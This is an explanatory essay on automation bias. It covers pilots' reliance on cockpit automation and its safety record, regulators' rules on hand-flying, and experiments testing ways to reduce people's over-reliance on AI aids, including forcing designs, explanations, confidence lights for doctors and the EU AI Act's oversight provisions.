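Manual flying skills hold up less well when pilots are judged by a stricter standard. In a 2016 study, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an instrument approach in a simulator without the autopilot or the guidance bars that show which way to steer. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance. These results are compatible with Casner's finding that pilots could still fly acceptably, because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely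 pilots flew.

These studies compare pilots with different amounts of practice at a single point in time. To show that automation caused the loss of skill, researchers would have to follow the same pilots as their practice declined. Long-haul pilots also differ from short-haul pilots in age, aircraft and how often they cross time zones.

Losing thinking skills could make pilots more likely to rely on failing automation than losing manual flying skills would. A pilot who flies a little roughly can still take over from a failing autopilot, but one who no longer keeps a mental picture of the aircraft's position may not notice a failure, having nothing to check the computer against. Such pilots may also stay confident in their own skills, because the computer hides their lapses in planning.

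Prinzel found that people's confidence in their own monitoring reduced the potential for complacency. But it also limited the strategies they used to manage their workload and increased other hazardous states of awareness, such as daydreaming, boredom and attention fixed too narrowly on one thing. Someone determined to do everything by hand may be too busy to notice a different problem.

### The safety case for and against more automation

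Prinzel reports that aviation incidents and accidents fell significantly as cockpit automation spread after 1970, while errors in how people and automation worked together increased. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) describes how airlines introduced systems that warn of terrain and other traffic, or keep the aircraft within safe limits, to prevent particular kinds of crash. But pilots needed to know more about how the automation worked than its designers had expected, and the automation sometimes created new distractions.

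Accident reports alone make automation look worse than it is, because a crash that automation prevents leaves no report. Suppose a fleet would have 20 crashes in 10 million flights without automation but has five with it, three of which involve pilots misusing it. An investigator reading the five reports would find automation misuse in 60 per cent of them, even though automation had cut the number of crashes by 15.

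Engines, weather radar, air traffic control and crew training also improved over the decades in which accidents fell, so the fall is not all due to automation. The evidence that automation prevents accidents is better for systems that target one type of accident, because researchers can see whether that type becomes rarer when airlines install the system.

Crews' dependence on automation can also cause accidents when the automation is not working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had skipped the checklist that would have shown that the wing flaps were not set, and the system that should have warned them was not working. It is impossible to tell from the wreckage whether the crew were counting on the warning, and therefore whether its absence contributed to the crash.

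In the experiment with 17 Army aviators, those who used automation more performed better. USAARL, the Army's aeromedical laboratory, estimates that each 10 per cent increase in use went with a task score 1.06 points higher. Their perceived workload did not fall. Although the automation made errors, using it less would usually have been a mistake.

A task force that US airlines set up in 1989 reached a similarly mixed view. It found that many of the expected benefits of automation had arrived, but questioned the assumption that it is always appropriate to use as much automation as is available. That left airlines to decide when pilots should use less.

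### What regulators ask of airlines

In 1996 a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed how crews worked with modern cockpits. Learmount, reporting on the review for the magazine Flight International, writes that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved. They also disagreed widely about which modes suited each phase of flight, and about whether to use the automation or switch it off in unusual situations. The team strongly criticised training and the lack of official standards for designing cockpits around human limitations.

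Pilots' disagreement about when to switch automation off helps to explain why some keep using it after it fails, as players did in Riley's game. A pilot who leaves it on may be acting on a reasonable view rather than ignoring a rule. An airline can reduce this uncertainty by stating the conditions for disconnecting, but this helps only when the crew can recognise those conditions.

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote flying by hand where appropriate, after flight data pointed to an increase in handling errors. The European regulator made a similar recommendation that year. Some months after the FAA alert, a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. It found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. It also found that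 they frequently prevent accidents by dealing with equipment failures and changing circumstances, and that accident statistics do not record these cases.

Since 2019, a rule has required US airlines to train their pilots in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and through instrument departures and arrivals. The pilots must also practise recovering from upsets, in which the aircraft reaches a dangerous angle or speed.

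The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management covers hand-flying, monitoring and the use of automation together. It holds pilots responsible for controlling the aircraft's path and energy whatever equipment is in use, and advises airlines to give them opportunities to fly by hand on normal flights as well as in simulators. Unlike the training rule, the guidance is not binding, so an airline can legally discourage its pilots from disconnecting the autopilot on ordinary flights.

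Australia's regulator, CASA, puts more emphasis on equipment. Extra hand-flying practice cannot correct a display that hides a failure. *Safety behaviours human factor for pilots 10 design automation* (2021), CASA's guide for pilots, quotes an older observation that many so-called pilot errors came from designs that ignored basic human limitations. More instruments and controls gave pilots more to analyse, so they took longer to assess a situation and act.

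Practising on real flights carries some risk, which airlines have to weigh against the benefit. Suppose pilots fly the approach by hand on one flight in 10, and this raises the chance of serious mishandling on those flights from one to two in a million. Over 10 million flights, the practice adds one serious event. If the automation fails in a way that requires hand-flying on one flight in 100,000, pilots will face 100 such failures over those 10 million flights. The practice is worthwhile if it prevents serious mishandling in more than one of them. Practising at quiet airports in clear weather would lower the risk, but would also make the practice less like the emergencies pilots need it for.

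## What makes people rely on aids more appropriately

Practice flying by hand makes pilots better able to take over from a failing autopilot. Many other measures are meant to improve people's decisions about whether to follow an aid. These measures succeed only if people follow wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often. A measure that just makes people suspicious will make them reject both kinds of advice more often.

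Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right on 80 of them, and follows 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. A prominent warning then lowers these rates to 80 and 40 per cent. The person avoids 4 mistakes on the 20 questions where the aid is wrong but makes 8 new ones on the other 80, so they make 4 more mistakes overall even though their over-reliance has fallen by a third. At these rates, the warning would reduce mistakes overall only if the aid were wrong more than a third of the time.

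In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis classed the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six. The groups can overlap, and at least four studies were in none of them. The positive group included studies of second opinions and of designs that make people think before they accept advice. Displays of the AI's uncertainty had no effect, and neither did two common kinds of explanation, similar examples and lists of the features that influenced the AI.

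These counts do not show how often remedies work. The negative group includes harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are not remedies. Thirteen studies reported how often people followed wrong advice, but only eight reported how often they rejected right advice, so some of the improvements may have come from people following less advice overall. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who may respond differently from professionals.

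### Telling people to check, and adding a second person

An employer's cheapest option is to tell people to check the aid. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, neither this instruction, a "Verify" prompt, nor a second crew member significantly reduced errors. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Students who had to verify every directive followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. With 32 crews in each group, the standard error of that difference is also about half an error, so the instruction might have prevented more than one of the six possible errors or none at all.

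Skitka reports that students whose training described omission and commission errors, and who also had to verify every directive, followed fewer wrong directives than either of the other groups. Their advantage over the students who only had to verify (2.59 against 3.31) is less certain, because scores varied widely within each group. The training did not help with unannounced events, possibly because people are prompted to check the gauges when a directive appears but have to keep watching them to catch an event that the aid misses.

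NASA researchers ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots in two-person crews, who also made both kinds of error. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation cannot show whether a second pilot helps. The student pairs shared one screen and one aid. A second person might catch more errors if they reached a conclusion without seeing the aid's answer or the first person's, but these experiments did not test this.

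Letting people see the aid fail during training works better than a warning, as the experiments with the simulated life-support system found.

### Holding people accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 181 non-pilots, and those held accountable for their accuracy checked more and made fewer errors. Accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because pilots already answer for their decisions every day. The pilots who felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students, but this is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

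In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance. The accountable students may have learned to reject the aid's wrong advice. But they would also have made equally many errors with either aid if they had ignored it, so the result doesn't show whether they kept using its correct advice.

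Extra checking did little harm in Skitka's simulations because the gauges were always right. A student who looked at them could tell whether a directive was right, and would lose only a little time. A radiologist has no such gauge, so if accountability makes them doubt the software without being able to tell when it is wrong, they will reject right suggestions as well.

What people are accountable for also matters. The two radiologists who felt legally compelled to follow up the software's findings were more likely to follow advice they doubted because they were thinking about accountability. A hospital that reviewed only the cases in which a doctor overrode the software would give all its doctors the same motive.

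### Deciding before seeing the advice

A person who sees an aid's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. Designers can prevent this with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people to make them think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three. One made people give an answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them revise it. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

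The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about 10 and chose a replacement that would taste similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants worked without it, and others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. The researchers excluded 49 other people who often chose ingredients that were not on the plate, so the results describe people who paid at least some attention.

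| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 per cent | 56 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 per cent | 8 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (calculated from the first two rows) | 40 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |

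The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not end it, since people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI when the AI was wrong. The designs also seem to have reduced how often people followed correct advice, by about 5 points. That drop could be due to chance, but it would explain why accuracy across all the meals hardly changed.

If the 5-point loss is real, forcing people to think helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. If the AI were wrong in one case in ten, forcing people to think would lower accuracy from about 66 to 63 per cent. A hospital should therefore not assume that a design tested with a poor aid will also help with a good one.

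Deciding first did not differ significantly from waiting or clicking, so the reduction in over-reliance is a result for the three designs combined. The reduction was also clear only for the first choice, which was the ingredient to replace. When the researchers counted the choice of replacement as well, people followed 26 per cent of the wrong suggestions with the forcing designs and 30 per cent without them, which was not a significant difference.

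*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) explains that deciding first is meant to keep people from anchoring on the AI's answer. But people who answer first may anchor on their own answer instead. The dermatologists who switched in only 10 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong had all answered before seeing its assessment.

The designs also take time, and users like them less. Waiting 30 seconds per case would add half an hour to a radiologist's 60 scans. If people must decide before seeing the aid's suggestion, the aid can improve their answer but cannot save them time, which was the main benefit for the most experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study. Buçinca's participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The participants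 who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick the one that leads to more over-reliance.

### Questions about a chatbot's plan

Asking people to do a task themselves before they see the AI's answer is impractical when the task is writing a whole report. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested remedies on choices with right and wrong answers, and much less on writing, where people want to work without interruption.

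Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter interruption in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as summarising a set of product reviews, and an AI system that listed the steps it would take and then produced a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about what the plan assumed, a second answered questions about how the result would change if one step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

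The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing reported mental effort. Asking both kinds of question had no further benefit. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design because people like it.

A plan to summarise product reviews might assume that every review is genuine, or that the most recent ones matter most. Asking people to name that assumption gives them something to check against what they know about the job, which a general instruction to be careful does not. The question still has to pass the test on good drafts, because people who sent every draft back for revision would also show little over-reliance.

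### When explanations help

Explaining an AI system's advice often makes people agree with it more without helping them spot bad reasons. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not examine its content. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people who saw verdicts on the photographs and the technical data, with explanations, followed more of both the wrong and the right advice.

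Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, summarise two earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted more advice when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on trust and could make the joint decisions of people and AI less accurate.

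An explanation is more useful when it makes the advice quicker to check. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a 200-page contract, is wrong 4 per cent of the time, and each mistake wastes an hour. Accepting every answer without checking wastes an average of 2.4 minutes per answer. If finding the relevant clause takes 5 minutes, a busy person can reasonably decide not to look. If the chatbot shows the clause beside its answer, checking takes 20 seconds and is worth doing. A paragraph of reasoning without the clause would take time to read and would not help the person tell whether the answer was right.

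*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research that fits this account. Explanations in general raised trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, but those that were easy to understand reduced over-reliance. Showing sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. But a reader who does not understand the clause in the contract example gains nothing from seeing it.

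Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, one that told people how biased an AI system was. Forty-eight Americans decided whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. Each participant worked without AI, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the system's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers designed the AI to be right half the time.

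| | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2 per cent | 59.4 per cent | 59.8 per cent |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9 per cent | 56.6 per cent |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Accuracy and agreement did not differ significantly with and without the chart, but people found the version with the chart significantly harder to use. Someone who ignored an AI that was right half the time would still agree with it in about 50 per cent of cases, so the recommendations raised agreement by about 9 points without the chart and 7 points with it.

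The chart could hardly have made people better at picking out wrong recommendations. The researchers generated its figures at random and balanced them across the recommendations, so a chart showing high bias did not indicate that a particular recommendation was wrong. With the chart, however, decisions differed less by sex and ethnicity, and 62.8 per cent of the people whom participants refused parole had reoffended, compared with 53.5 per cent without it. Explanations can therefore change people's decisions without changing how often they follow the AI.

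Other studies have produced conflicting results for nearly every kind of explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined 37 studies and found contradictory results on trust, mental workload and automation bias. For example, short documents describing a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute the contradictions partly to researchers describing their tasks too vaguely and testing too few of the system's intended users. They also note that experts often don't need an explanation of a single recommendation, because they can judge the raw data themselves, and would rather know how the system works overall.

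### A warning light for doctors

An aid can also flag which of its answers people should doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 doctors trained in using language models. Each doctor diagnosed six patients from written descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the patients.

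For one group, the screen also showed the chatbot's accuracy on standard medical tests, and gave each recommendation a percentage rating and a coloured light. According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration for the trial, the rating was the average confidence of three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if this average was below the chatbot's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green at 100 per cent.

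Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the ratings may have made up for about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the earlier trial used an older chatbot and different doctors.

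The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six patients, so it doesn't show whether doctors made less use of the three correct recommendations. If the ratings had no effect on scores for those three patients, they raised scores by about 15 points for the three with faulty recommendations. If the ratings discouraged doctors from following the correct recommendations and lowered scores there by 5 points, the gain for the faulty ones was about 20 points.

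Both possibilities produce the same result in a trial where half the advice is wrong, but not in a clinic. With a chatbot that is wrong for one patient in 10, doctors would gain about 1.5 points on average in the first case and lose about 2.5 in the second. There is some reason to worry about the second, because correct advice got a green light only if all three models rated it at 100 per cent. If two rated it at 100 and the third at 97, it got an orange light.

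The lights may also work less well on a chatbot's own mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, and one of the three judges was GPT-5.1, which would probably not have made them. A chatbot is likely to be confident in its own mistakes, and other models trained on similar text may share them. If other models can pick out most of the wrong recommendations, a hospital could have them send the advice back for correction before any doctor sees it.

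The trial cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. The lights seem more likely to have helped, because the accuracy figure was the same for every patient and so gave doctors no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. The pilots in the icing experiment also did better with a confidence display that changed from moment to moment than with knowledge of the aid's overall reliability.

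### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some of them.

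The experiments offer limited evidence that awareness helps. It helped Skitka's students when the aid gave wrong directives, but not when the aid failed to announce an event. In the Pakistani team's earlier trial, faulty recommendations lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors had been trained to use language models.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. In general, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there are exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because Skitka's pairs, who watched the same screen together, did no better than people working alone. But even separate reviewers may make the same mistake if both see the system's proposed match.

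Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Such policies can do harm by making a faulty system seem safe and by shifting blame to the person supervising it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show that the planned oversight works. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, describes a growing number of incidents in which AI systems failed and their users did not notice or correct the failure. It examines causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users.

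A defender of the Act could reply that Article 14 regulates the system's design as well as the person's attention, and that imperfect oversight still stops some errors. In the primary-care experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, but all of them would have stood without human review. They also rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones. Whether such oversight does more good than harm therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. An agency could test this before using the system by giving its overseers a mixture of right and wrong outputs, since someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only errors.
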